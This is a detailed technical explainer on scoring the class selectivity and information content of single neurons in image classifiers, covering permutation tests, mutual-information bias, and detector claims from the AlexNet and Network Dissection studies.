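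A small calculation shows why AUC fails. Suppose that a neuron is active on all 50 bus images and no others, and that half of the bus labels are missing. The 25 images without a label now count as false alarms, but they are 25 out of 49,975. The AUC falls from 1 to 0.9998, and informedness would fall only to 0.9995. Precision falls from 1 to 0.5, and F1 from 1 to 0.67. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the names precision and recall, because they treat the label as a prediction of the activation instead of the reverse.)

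When a class is rare, it is best to report informedness together with precision at the same threshold. Average precision combines the two kinds of error without requiring a threshold. One ranks all images by activation and averages the precision at the rank of each image in the class. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses it to find selective neurons in language models, with sentences in place of images. If tied images share the precision of their whole group, then for class 1, A scores 0.85, B scores 0.45 and C scores 1.

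### Where the class selectivity index misleads

Two more neurons show how far the scores can diverge. The first is C with 4 added to every output, so it outputs 12 on class 1 and 4 on everything else. The second outputs 10 on one image of class 1 and 0 on the other 399 images.

| Score | A | B | C | C plus 4 | One image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
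| Top-60 precision | 1 | about 0.5 | 1 | 1 | about 0.3 |
| 1 − H/log₂ C, from activation rates | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum informedness, class 1 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| AUC, class 1 | 0.9 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 0.505 |

The neuron that is active on one image has an index of 1. Its mean for class 1 is only 0.1, but all other means are zero, and the index depends on the ratio of the means, not their size. The index would still be 1 if the neuron were active on one image out of a million. Gale and colleagues use this case to argue that a high index may reflect a few images rather than a class. Leavitt and Morcos give a similar example for CIFAR-10, a neuron active only on ten cat images. Its index is 1, but its precision among the top 1,000 images is 0.11, barely above the minimum of 0.1 for ten classes.

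More commonly, a neuron with a high index is active on, say, 5% of the images in one class and almost no images from other classes. Its index is high mainly because its activations in the other classes are nearly all zero.

Conversely, adding 4 to every output of C lowers the index from 1 to 8/16 = 0.5, even though the classes still differ by 8 and a threshold between 4 and 12 still separates them perfectly. Gale and colleagues construct an extreme example, in which a neuron has high activations for all classes but slightly higher ones for one class. The images that activate it most all come from that class, so its precision is 1, but its index is only 0.06.

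This matters for real networks because the next layer can undo a constant offset by changing its biases, the constants its neurons add to their weighted inputs, so C and C plus 4 can be equally useful to the network. Precision, informedness and AUC use only the order of the images, so an offset doesn't change them.

Negative activations cause a more basic problem. If a neuron's class means before the ReLU are 3, −1, −1 and −1, the index is (3 + 1)/(3 − 1) = 2, above its supposed maximum. With means of −1, −3, −3 and −3, it is 2/(−4) = −0.5, although the first class still has the highest mean. If the highest mean is 1 and the others are −1, the denominator is zero.

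Leavitt and Morcos had this problem with leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of removing them, and with weighted sums of neurons. They subtracted the minimum activation before computing the index, so that the lowest value became zero. This brings the index back between 0 and 1 but makes it depend on the most extreme image. If the means are 3, −1, −1 and −1 and the minimum is −2, the shifted means are 5, 1, 1 and 1, and the index is 0.67. If one more image has an activation of −10, the shifted means become about 13, 9, 9 and 9, and the index falls to 0.18. For such neurons, a score based on the order of the activations is probably better. The same applies to many current vision transformers, because their usual activation function, GELU, also outputs small negative values.

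### The noise floor

Even a neuron with no class preference gets a positive index, because the highest of many class means tends to be an overestimate. The value that chance alone produces is called the noise floor.

Take the ImageNet validation set, with 1,000 classes of 50 images, and a neuron whose activations have the same distribution in every class, with a standard deviation equal to the mean μ. This is a moderate spread for a distribution with a spike at zero and a long tail. Each class mean then has a standard error of μ/√50 = 0.14μ. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the centre, so

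μ_max ≈ μ · (1 + 3.24 × 0.14) ≈ 1.46μ,
SI ≈ (1.46 − 1) / (1.46 + 1) ≈ 0.19.

An index of 0.19 on this dataset is therefore no evidence of selectivity for such a neuron. The same calculation gives only about 0.03 on the CIFAR-10 test set, which has ten classes of 1,000 images each. Leavitt and Morcos report an average index of 0.22 for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, which is well above 0.03. On the ImageNet validation set, an index of 0.22 could be almost entirely noise.

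Neurons that are rarely active get a much higher index by chance. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on a random 5% of images and 0 otherwise. With 50 images per class, an average of 2.5 will activate the neuron, but the class with the most, out of 1,000, will probably have eight or nine. The index is then about 0.55, even though the neuron is not selective. In convolutional layers, averaging over the feature map usually reduces the spread of activations, which lowers the index expected by chance.

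Other scores also have floors. With 1,000 classes of 50 images and continuous activations, an unselective neuron's best class would have a maximum informedness of roughly 0.27 and an AUC of about 0.63. Top-60 precision has a low floor of 0.03, because 60 random images rarely include more than two from the same class.

### Shuffling the labels

Since the floor depends on the neuron as well as on the dataset, it is better to measure it than to calculate it. The usual way is a permutation test:

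1. Keep the neuron's activations as they are, and randomly reassign the class labels among the images.
2. Recompute the score in exactly the same way, including the choice of the best class.
3. Repeat this many times to obtain the distribution of scores under chance.
4. Compare the real score with this distribution.

Shuffling breaks any link between activation and class but preserves the neuron's zeros, its tail and the class sizes. The best class must be chosen again after every shuffle. Fixing it in advance, e.g. at "school bus", would make the floor too low, because the real score comes from the best of 1,000 classes and each shuffled score would come from only one. If b of K shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(K + 1).

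A score that cannot be negative has an expected value above zero even when the variables are unrelated. For this reason, *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing Test, compares its scores with the results of label shuffling and related permutations rather than with zero.

For neuron A, shuffling the labels gives an index of about 0.13, far below the real value of 1. For the neuron that is active on one image, the index is 1 after every shuffle, because whichever class that image is assigned to has a positive mean and the others have a mean of zero. The p-value is therefore 1, and the neuron's perfect score is not evidence of selectivity.

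At a significance level of 5%, about 205 of 4,096 unselective neurons would pass the test by chance. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025) shuffled each neuron's activity 10,000 times and applied Holm's correction with α = 0.01. This correction compares the smallest of m p-values with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the smallest p-value would have to be below 0.0000024, but 10,000 shuffles can't give one below 0.0001. Testing a layer of that size would take over 400,000 shuffles per neuron, or a less strict correction that tolerates a small share of false positives.

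Another way to remove the bias from picking the best class, which takes less computation, is to choose the class on one half of the images and compute the index on the other half. An unselective neuron then scores about zero on average, sometimes slightly below. This method doesn't give a p-value, and it leaves half as many images per class for each step.

Passing the test also doesn't mean that the selectivity is strong or that training produced it. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019) simulated networks of nerve cells with random connections and measured how well each cell's activity separated two kinds of stimulus. In one network, about 30% of the cells had an AUC outside the range that shuffled labels produced. Across 14 networks, however, the AUC's average distance from 0.5 was only 0.04. With enough images, a permutation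 test will detect even the slight preferences that random weights produce. Finding out how much of a neuron's selectivity comes from training also requires scoring the same network with its initial random weights.

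## How much does one neuron's output tell about the class?

Selectivity scores don't measure how much a neuron's activation alone reveals about an image's label. Neuroscientists often measure how much a nerve cell's response reveals about a stimulus by treating the cell as a noisy channel, as in *Estimating mutual information in high dimensions via classification error* (2016), because the same stimulus produces different responses on different occasions. A neuron in a trained classifier gives the same activation every time for the same image, but its activation is still a noisy signal of the label because images in the same class differ.

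### How an activation changes the odds

Before one knows the activation, the odds of class c against all other classes depend only on how common c is. An activation a multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio,

L(a) = p(a | c) / p(a | not c).

Neuron B from the previous section is active on 80% of the images in classes 1 and 2 and on none in classes 3 and 4. The odds of class 1 start at 1 to 3. When B is active, L = 3 and the odds become even. When B is inactive, L = 0.2/0.73 = 0.27, and the probability of class 1 falls from 25% to 8%.

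With many classes, even a high likelihood ratio can leave a class improbable. The bus neuron described earlier has L = 0.9/0.01 = 90 when active. Among 1,000 equally common classes, this raises the odds of a bus to only about 1 to 11, which is why the neuron's precision was so low.

A common summary of how far apart the two distributions lie is d-prime, the gap between their means in units of spread:

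d′ = (μ_c − μ_rest) / s,

where s² is the average of the variances inside and outside the class. It is Cohen's d with all images outside the class as the reference. If both distributions are bell curves with the same spread, d-prime also determines the likelihood ratio at every activation:

L(a) = exp(d′ · z − d′²/2), with z = (a − μ_rest) / s.

For d′ = 2, an activation at the class mean gives a likelihood ratio of L = e² ≈ 7.4. An activation halfway between the two means gives L = 1, which leaves the odds of the class unchanged.

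Real activations rarely follow bell curves, because of the spike at zero. Neuron A, which is active on 80 images of class 1 and no other images, has a d-prime of 2.83. One can't tell from this value that class 1 is certain when A is active and has a probability of 6% when A's activation is zero.

### Mutual information

Mutual information averages over all activations and all classes:

I = Σ P(c) · p(a | c) · log₂ [p(a | c) / p(a)], summed over c and a.

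The fraction in brackets equals P(c | a) / P(c), the factor by which knowing the activation multiplies the probability of the image's true class. Mutual information is the average logarithm of this factor. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely alternatives.

An equivalent form is easier to calculate. Mutual information is the entropy of the neuron's activation over all images minus its average entropy within a class. Write h(p) for the entropy of a neuron that is active with probability p and otherwise off, so h(0.5) = 1 bit. Then

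Mutual information measures how much a neuron's output reduces uncertainty about the class. Suppose there are four equally common classes and each neuron is either on or off for a given image. The mutual information is then the entropy of the neuron's output over all images, minus the average entropy of its output within each class. Let h(p) be the entropy, in bits, of an output that is on with probability p. Neuron A is on for 80% of the images in one class and none in the others, so it provides h(0.2) − h(0.8)/4 = 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54 bits. Neuron B is on for 80% of the images in each of two classes and none in the other two, so it provides h(0.4) − 2 · h(0.8)/4 = 0.97 − 0.36 = 0.61 bits. Neuron C is on for every image in one class and none in the others, so it provides h(0.25) − 0 = 0.81 bits.

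Neuron C is active on every image of class 1 and no others. It gives the most information, but still less than half of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four classes. B is less selective than A but more informative. A is inactive on 320 of the 400 images, and its inactivity gives little information about the class. B is active on a share of the images closer to half, so its inactivity rules out more.

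| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| d-prime, class 1 | 2.83 | 1.26 | infinite |
| L for class 1 when active | infinite | 3 | infinite |
| L for class 1 when inactive | 0.2 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

Mutual information stays the same under any invertible rescaling of the response, as Schneidman, Bialek and Berry note in *An information theoretic approach to the functional classification of neurons*. Adding 4 to every output of C therefore leaves its mutual information at 0.81 bits but lowers its class selectivity index to 0.5. A neuron that is active for every class except class 1 also gives 0.81 bits, because the direction of the response doesn't matter. A neuron that always outputs 1 for class 1, 2 for class 2, and so on gives the full 2 bits with an index of only 0.33.

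Naming one of 1,000 equally likely classes takes log₂ 1,000 = 9.97 bits. A neuron read only as on or off can provide at most one bit. It reaches this limit if it is active on every image of half the classes and on none of the others. A perfect bus detector provides an average of only h(0.001) = 0.011 bits, where h is the binary entropy function, because for 999 images in 1,000 it is off, which rules out just one class.

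Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, therefore also compute a value for each class, the specific information:

D(c) = Σ p(a | c) · log₂ [p(a | c) / p(a)], summed over a.

Mutual information is the average of D(c) over the images' classes. For the bus detector, D(c) is 9.97 bits for buses and 0.0014 bits for every other class. Amjad and colleagues use a neuron's highest D(c) as a score called Kullback-Leibler selectivity. A scores 1.2 bits, B 0.74 and C 2, so A ranks above B, as it does on the class selectivity index. B's highest value comes from classes 3 and 4, for which B is never active, so a high score can mean that a neuron is reliably silent for a class.

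### Batch normalisation

A change in training can also lower neurons' class selectivity while raising their mutual information with the class. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, brings each neuron's input to a standard mean and spread over each batch of images, then applies a learned scale and offset. Morcos and colleagues compared four CIFAR-10 networks trained with it and four trained without it. Many neurons in the networks without batch normalisation had a high class selectivity index. The index was substantially lower in the networks with it, but mutual information was higher. They concluded that batch normalisation favours neurons with information about several classes over neurons with information about only one.

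A neuron can have a lower selectivity index and still give more information about the class. With ten equally common classes, a neuron that is active on every image of one class and on no others has an index of 1 and gives h(0.1) = 0.47 bits. If it is active for five classes instead, its index falls to 0.38 but it gives one bit.

Batch normalisation probably pushes neurons towards being active on about half of images, because it keeps their inputs centred near zero and the ReLU passes only the positive ones. A neuron that is active on only 2% of images can give at most 0.14 bits about the class when read as on or off, however selective it is.

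The networks without batch normalisation also contained dead neurons, which are inactive on every image and so have a selectivity index of 0 and carry no information about the class. Having fewer dead neurons would raise both measures, so it could explain part of the rise in information but not the fall in selectivity.

Amjad and colleagues found a similar rise in information in fully connected CIFAR-10 networks trained with batch normalisation and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Deeper layers had more active neurons, and these were individually more informative. However, they also had higher Kullback-Leibler selectivity. This score can rise when a neuron becomes reliably silent for one class, so it need not follow the class selectivity index. The rise in information therefore appeared in two kinds of network, but the fall in selectivity may depend on the index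 that Morcos and colleagues chose.

### Estimates from a limited number of images

The calculations above assume that the distributions are known. In practice, we sort the activations into bins, count the images of each class in each bin, and compute mutual information from the resulting shares. This estimate is usually too high. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* notes that, like other scores that can't be negative, it tends to come out above zero even when the true value is zero. Suppose a neuron is active on a random half of all images, and there are two classes of ten images each. If it happens to be active on six images of one class and four of the other, the estimate is 0.03 bits, although the neuron has no class preference.

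With N images, the average excess is roughly

(bins − 1)(classes − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

provided that images of every class occupy all the bins. For 20 bins and the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, this is 0.27 bits. Reading each neuron as on or off reduces it to 0.014 bits. But a perfect bus detector's true information is only 0.011 bits, so a neuron that is active at random can appear more informative than the detector.

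With 20 bins and the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, bias raises the estimate by only 0.01 bits. Morcos and colleagues don't state how many bins they used, but bias of this size is unlikely to explain their result.

The formula becomes unreliable when the bins contain few images. According to *Efficient population coding of naturalistic whisker motion in the ventro-posterior medial thalamus*, how well the bias can be corrected depends on the number of trials per stimulus relative to the number of possible responses. For images, this ratio is the number of images per class divided by the number of bins. With 20 bins, it is 2.5 for ImageNet's validation set and 50 for CIFAR-10's test set. The median in that study's recordings was about 19.

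*Describing complex cells in primary visual cortex* adds that the bias depends on how many bins contain data. A neuron whose activations have a spike at zero and a long tail leaves many upper bins empty for most classes, so its bias on ImageNet should be below 0.27 bits.

There are several ways to reduce the problem:

- One can shuffle the labels, as in the permutation test described earlier, and subtract the average information that remains. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* does this with 100 shuffles for each cell separately.
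- Another method estimates entropy from samples of different sizes M, fits the curve H_true + c₁/M + c₂/M², and takes H_true as the corrected value. *Rate, not selectivity, determines neuronal population coding accuracy in auditory cortex* uses it.
- Fewer bins also help. *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex* uses only three, each with the same number of responses, for an average of 26.5 trials per stimulus.

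*Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* reports that shuffling slightly overcorrects when the true information is high. Neuron C is always active for class 1 and never for the others, so its estimate has essentially no upward bias. Subtracting the shuffled estimate would still lower it by about 0.005 bits, because shuffling spreads the neuron's activity over all four classes.

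Coarse bins discard some of the true information along with the bias, but this may not matter much for ranking neurons. Amjad and colleagues used two bins, and finer ones barely changed their rankings. Two bins also have the advantage of measuring only information that a single threshold can extract. If a neuron encodes each class in its own narrow range of activations, a single threshold would miss some of that information.

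### Measurements in image networks

In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) measured how much information single neurons carry about the class in VGG-16, a 16-layer ImageNet classifier. They recorded 250 random neurons per layer on 1,500 images, counting each position in a feature map as a separate neuron. To estimate the information, they sorted activations into 20 bins and corrected for bias. Information about the class stayed low for about the first half of the network. It rose smoothly in the last convolutional layers and then abruptly in the fully connected ones. A network with random weights showed no such trend, so the rise comes from training.

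Muratore and colleagues don't state how many classes the 1,500 images covered. If they covered all 1,000, each class would have had one or two images, too few for any correction to work well. The trend is more trustworthy than the values because it is supported by a separate experiment, in which they trained linear classifiers to distinguish ten ImageNet classes using the activations of 100 neurons in one layer. Accuracy rose through the later convolutional layers, as single-neuron information did, and was nearly perfect in the final layers. In the first half of the network, accuracy was about the same for the trained and random versions.

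*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) measured the same quantity in a spiking ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Each neuron in this network either fires or doesn't at each of four time steps, so its activation is a count from 0 to 4. Neurons in deeper layers again carried more information about the class. They fired about 0.07 times per image on average, which limits them to about 0.4 bits each on average, compared with the 6.64 bits needed to identify one of the 100 classes.

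### Why the information doesn't add up

A layer can give much less or much more information about the class than the sum of what its neurons give individually. Measured separately, A, B and C give amounts that add up to 1.96 bits, almost the 2 bits needed to identify the class, but their combined outputs give only 1.26 bits. C already shows whether an image belongs to class 1, so A adds nothing to it, even though A is more selective than B. B adds 0.45 bits to C because it helps to distinguish class 2 from classes 3 and 4.

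Two neurons can also be informative together when neither is informative alone. In an example from Amjad and colleagues, an image belongs to the first of two classes if exactly one of the neurons is active, and to the second otherwise. Each neuron alone gives zero bits of information about the class, while the pair gives one bit.

Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025), in *Shannon observables*, summarize the overlap as an average degree of redundancy,

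r = (sum of the neurons' individual information) / (information of all neurons together).

The ratio r measures how many neurons, on average, can provide the same piece of information on their own. Three identical neurons have r = 3, and the pair above has r = 0. For A, B and C, r = 1.96/1.26 = 1.56. Computing r doesn't require estimating how each pair or triple of neurons interacts, so the number of terms grows only linearly with the size of the layer. It does require estimating the joint information in the denominator, which is difficult for thousands of neurons.

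Redundancy also explains how individual neurons can become more informative about the class with depth while a layer's total information can't. Each layer computes its activations from the previous layer alone, so it can't gain information about the class. In networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, Amjad and colleagues found that individual neurons were more informative in the second of two 100-neuron layers than in the first. The sum of the neurons' values rose while the total could not, so r must have increased. On CIFAR-10, the rise was small and less consistent.

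Dropout favors networks that store the same information more than once. Morcos and colleagues point out that copying a neuron's information to several others can make a network robust to losing that neuron during training.

How much information a group of neurons gives about the class depends on how well the neurons complement each other. Ten neurons, each active for a different half of 1,000 classes, could give every class its own pattern of on and off, which would identify the class completely. Each neuron would have a class selectivity index of only 0.33. Ten neurons that each perfectly detect a different class would together give 0.11 bits.

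In the brain, the total information that a group of nerve cells carries about a stimulus levels off as the group grows. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) calculated this total for recorded cells. In one analysis, 71 cells removed half of the uncertainty about the stimulus, but it took 513 to come within 1% of the maximum information. These estimates assume that the cells respond independently once the stimulus is fixed. Neurons in an image classifier often do not respond independently within a class, because a feature such as a red background can activate many of them at once in some images of the class but not in others.

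## Does a high score mean that the neuron detects the class?

A high score usually doesn't mean that the neuron detects the class, at least in hidden layers. A neuron that detects a class would be active for most images of the class and few other images, so one could use its activation to tell whether the class is present. Neurons that fail this test badly can still have a selectivity index or a top-image precision close to 1. Gale and colleagues showed this by computing several scores for the same neurons in AlexNet.

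### Different scores for the same neurons

They took random samples of 233 neurons from conv5, 2,738 from fc6 and 2,239 from fc7, AlexNet's last three hidden layers. For each neuron, they used the 721,536 images that AlexNet classified correctly to compute the class selectivity index, the precision among the 60 images that activated it most strongly, the maximum informedness, and the recall at perfect precision and at 95% precision.

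In fc7, 1,487 neurons, two thirds of the sample, had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No neuron in any of the three layers completely separated a class from the rest. The highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08, for neuron 255 of fc7, whose preferred class is monarch butterflies. This neuron has an index of 0.90 and a precision of 0.97, but at least one image of another class activated it more strongly than 92% of the monarch images did.

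Recall at perfect precision is a strict measure, and a larger dataset has more odd images that can lower it. But the neurons did similarly badly when Gale and colleagues allowed 5% of the images above the threshold to come from other classes, so a few stray images can't fully explain the poor results.

The index and precision also rank neurons differently. This table shows the neuron with the highest index and the neuron with the highest precision in each layer, with precision computed over the top 100 images.

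| Neuron | Highest in its layer for | Index | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv5.78 | index | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| fc6.582 | index | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| fc7.31 | index | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| conv5.0 | precision | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| fc6.1199 | precision | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| fc7.255 | precision | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Neuron fc6.582 has the highest index in its layer, yet only one of the 100 images that activate it most strongly belongs to its supposed preferred class. Across all neurons, the correlation between index and precision was 0.38. Maximum informedness was almost unrelated to index or precision, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.15.

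Neuron fc6.1199, the butterfly neuron from the first section, does well on all three scores, with a precision of 0.98 among the top 60 images, an index of 0.92 and a maximum informedness of 0.82. By the usual standard of a precision above 0.75, it is a monarch butterfly detector. However, 72 of the 1,241 butterfly images don't activate it at all, and no threshold works well. A threshold that admits only the top 60 images captures 59 butterfly images but misses the other 95%. The threshold with the highest informedness captures most butterfly images, but Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above it show something else.

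### Why nearly all the alarms are false

An informedness of 0.82 is compatible with an error share of about 99% for the same reason as in the earlier bus example: the class is rare. Only about one image in 581 shows a monarch butterfly. Suppose, for illustration, that the neuron has a recall of 0.94 and a false-alarm rate of 0.12, which gives the informedness of 0.82. Then

hits = 0.94 × 1,241 ≈ 1,167
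false alarms = 0.12 × 720,295 ≈ 86,435
precision = 1,167 / (1,167 + 86,435) ≈ 0.013.

Only 1.3% of the images above the threshold are butterflies. If the experimenter had instead compared the 1,241 butterfly images with 1,241 random other images, the same neuron would have had a precision of 0.94/(0.94 + 0.12), or 89%.

The published counts for this neuron are consistent with this. It was active for 121,586 images, of which 1,169 (about 1%) were butterflies. However, it was active for only about 17% of the images of other classes.

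These counts also show that the paper uses "false alarm rate" in two senses. The methods section gives the usual definition, the share of images outside the class that lie above the threshold. The results section reports a minimum of 0.96 across all neurons. Under the usual definition, a rate of 0.96 would limit informedness to 0.04, and the rate for fc6.1199 can't exceed 0.17 at any threshold above zero. The reported values must therefore be the share of above-threshold images that lie outside the class, or one minus precision. The results for the top 60 images also fit this definition, because the paper gives a false alarm rate of 0.02 for one wrong image out of 60.

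The highest informedness of any neuron was 0.91, for neuron 3290, which also prefers monarch butterflies. With that informedness and 1,241 butterflies, at most about 98% of the images above the threshold can be something else, but Gale and colleagues report over 99%. This small discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion.

Whether a precision of 1% is a problem depends partly on what one expects of a single neuron. When fc6.1199 is above the threshold in the example, the odds of a butterfly rise about eightfold, which is useful information for later layers to combine with other evidence. But for half of the images above the threshold to show butterflies, the neuron's false-alarm rate would have to be 0.16% instead of 12%. Precision also depends as much on the dataset as on the neuron, so the same neuron would look like a good detector in a collection of photographs from a butterfly house.

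### What people see in synthetic images

Activation maximisation doesn't depend on how common a class is, because it constructs images that activate the neuron strongly. Gale and colleagues tested whether such images show recognisable objects. They made a panel of 100 synthetic images for each neuron, and five or six paid volunteers judged each of 3,299 panels. The volunteers decided whether the images had an object, an animal or a place in common and, if so, named it. A shared colour, shape or texture counted as a "no".

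| | conv5 | fc6 | fc8 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
| Neurons with at least 80% "yes" | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Of these, name matches the strongest photograph | 34.1% | 23.3% | 95.4% |
| Of these, name matches the class with the highest mean | 0% | 18.9% | 94.6% |

The volunteers usually recognised the right object for output neurons, which have a class by design, so the method works when there is a class to find. For neurons in the hidden layers, they rarely agreed that there was an object, and when they did, it was usually not the neuron's preferred class. For example, everyone saw dogs for neuron 183 of conv5, and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

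The conv5 percentages in the last two rows are based on only about 11 neurons, so they are very imprecise. The low share of "yes" answers doesn't show that hidden neurons don't detect a consistent feature, because a neuron that detects stripes would have counted as a "no" under the instructions.

### Network Dissection and the bus neurons

The best-known evidence for detectors in hidden layers comes from Network Dissection, the method that matches activation maps to annotated regions. It looks for a concept inside the image and doesn't use the image's class. Its dataset, Broden, has about 60,000 images and over a thousand concepts, including objects, parts, materials, colours and textures. For each concept in an image, a map marks every pixel that shows it with a 1 and all others with a 0. The method compares this map with a map of where the neuron is active and computes

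IoU = (pixels marked 1 in both maps) / (pixels marked 1 in at least one map).

IoU stands for intersection over union. If it exceeds 0.04, Network Dissection labels the neuron a detector for the concept.

An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. If buses cover 1,000 pixels and the neuron is active on 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough to reach it (77/1,923 = 0.04), so 92% of the active area can lie outside the buses. The threshold is still well above chance, since two unrelated regions that each cover 1% of all pixels have an expected IoU of about 0.005. An IoU of 0.04 therefore shows that the neuron's activity is associated with buses, but not that the neuron detects them.

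Gale and colleagues examined 49 neurons that had passed this test for "bus". Seven were in a VGG-16 and 17 in a GoogLeNet, both trained to recognise scenes from the Places-365 dataset, and 25 were in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet. The test images were 100 photographs from each ImageNet class. Three of the classes are kinds of bus, so 300 of the 100,000 images were of buses.

All 49 neurons had a higher mean activation for buses than for other images, in some cases about ten times higher. At least 93% of the bus images activated each neuron, but so did 22% to 97% of the other images, depending on the neuron. The highest precision any neuron reached among its top 100 images was 0.58. Nine neurons, including the one with the highest IoU in the GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, had no buses among their top 100 images.

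The results are less negative than they look. Buses make up only 0.3% of the images, so a precision of 0.58 is nearly 200 times chance. The two tests also use different labels. A street scene with the ImageNet label "traffic light" may well contain a bus, and a neuron's response to it counts as a false alarm here but would count as correct in Network Dissection. The high activation rates for other images are weak evidence on their own, because a convolutional neuron counts as active if its template matches anywhere in the image. But mislabelled street scenes probably can't explain the nine neurons for which the most strongly activating images include no buses.

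### Detectors of something else

Much of the disagreement is about what these neurons are supposed to detect. Gale and colleagues think that fc6.1199 responds to an unknown feature that is more common in monarch butterfly images than in others. Suppose this feature is an orange and black pattern that occurs in 94% of the butterfly images and 12% of the rest. The 86,435 false alarms in the example would then be correct detections of the pattern, and the neuron would be an excellent detector of the pattern despite being a poor detector of butterflies.

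Oikarinen and colleagues use an invented example to show how a label that is too narrow or too broad affects the scores. A neuron is active for pets, and the probe dataset has six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. In the terms used here, the label "dog" gives a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.67, because the cat counts as a false alarm. The label "animal" gives a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5. Only "pet" gives 1 for both. At its best threshold, fc6.1199 has high recall and low precision, as one would expect if "monarch butterfly" is too narrow a label.

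This defence is hard to refute, because any neuron that prefers a class responds to something more common in that class. To show that the neuron detects a particular feature, one has to name the feature, label it in images both inside and outside the preferred class, and find that recall and precision are both high. Network Dissection names and labels features, but its threshold of 0.04 doesn't require high recall or high precision.

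Gale and colleagues concede that how selective a neuron must be to count as a detector is partly a question of terminology. The strictest standard is perfect separation. A looser one requires a threshold at which the neuron has more hits than misses and responds more often to the class than to other images. Neuron fc6.1199 meets the looser standard if "more often" means at a higher rate (0.94 for the class against 0.12 for other images), but not if it means to a larger number of images (1,167 against 86,435). Removing selective neurons tends to harm classification of their preferred class most, as a later section discusses, but this could also happen if a neuron detected only a feature correlated with the class.

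Gale and colleagues describe earlier work by Bowers and others that found neurons meeting the strictest standard, perfect selectivity, in recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. One neuron was more active for every word containing the letter "j" than for any word without it. Such neurons appeared when the network had to remember a series of words, but not when it learned words one at a time. This may be because distributed patterns for several words blend together, while separate neurons for each item keep them apart. An image classifier handles one image at a time, so it has less need for such neurons. But the recurrent networks were also very small, and Gale and colleagues note that size could explain the difference instead.

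### Testing labels on new images

A neuron's label can be tested on images that were not used to choose it. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) did this for a ResNet50V2 that sorts images into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, highways and streets. They examined the 64 neurons of its last hidden layer.

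To find a label, they first collected the images that activated a neuron to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. A program then searched a hierarchy of about two million categories from Wikipedia for a description that fits the objects in the first group but not those in the second. This kind of search is called concept induction. The program ranks descriptions by coverage,

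coverage = (strong images that fit + weak images that don't fit) / (all strong and weak images).

Coverage was above 0.96 for every active neuron, but this is little evidence that the descriptions are right, because few images activate a neuron close to its maximum. If 5 images activate a neuron strongly and 995 activate it weakly, a description that fits none of them has a coverage of 0.995. The description "paper towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of the new images of paper towels and jars activated its neuron.

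The new images came from Google Images, with the label as the search term. Dalal and colleagues considered a label confirmed if at least 80% of these target images activated the neuron. They confirmed the labels of 20 of the 50 neurons that were active at all. They then tested whether these 20 neurons had higher activations for further target images than for images of the other labels. The difference was statistically significant for 19 of them.

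The difference between the two activation rates is the informedness at that threshold, and it varied widely among the confirmed labels:

| Neuron | Label | Target images active | Other images active | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | open fireplace, coffee table | 88.5% | 16.4% | 0.72 |
| 1 | crosswalk | 88.7% | 28.9% | 0.60 |
| 49 | footboard, chain | 88.9% | 66.7% | 0.22 |
| 0 | building | 89.0% | 72.3% | 0.17 |
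| 43 | central reservation | 95.5% | 85.0% | 0.11 |

Only neuron 0 failed the significance test, but as with the permutation test, a very small p-value doesn't make a neuron a detector. Neuron 43 passed with p below 0.00001, although it is active for 85% of the images that should leave it inactive. Its mean activation was 7.4 for images of central reservations (the strips between the two sides of a highway) and 3.7 for other images, so a higher threshold would separate the two groups better.

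The paper describes an image as activating a neuron if the activation reaches 80% of the neuron's maximum, but the percentages above can't be based on that cutoff. For neuron 1, the cutoff would be 8.72. If 91% of the target images in the second test had exceeded it, as the paper states, their mean activation would have been at least 7.9, but it was 4.17. A later paper by the same group lists matching percentages under "activation above zero", which is almost certainly the cutoff used for these figures.

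That later paper, *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024), measures the share of non-target images that activate each neuron as the threshold rises, which it calls the error margin. For neuron 43, the error margin falls from 85% at a threshold of zero to 58% at a fifth of the maximum, 20% at two fifths and 3% at three fifths. For the crosswalk neuron, it falls from 28% to 7%, 1.5% and 0.5% at the same thresholds.

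The table gives recall only for a threshold of zero, however, so it does not show how much recall falls as the threshold rises. The crosswalk neuron's maximum activation was 10.90, and its median activation for target images in the earlier test was 4.13. A threshold at two fifths of the maximum, or 4.36, would therefore miss more than half of the crosswalks.

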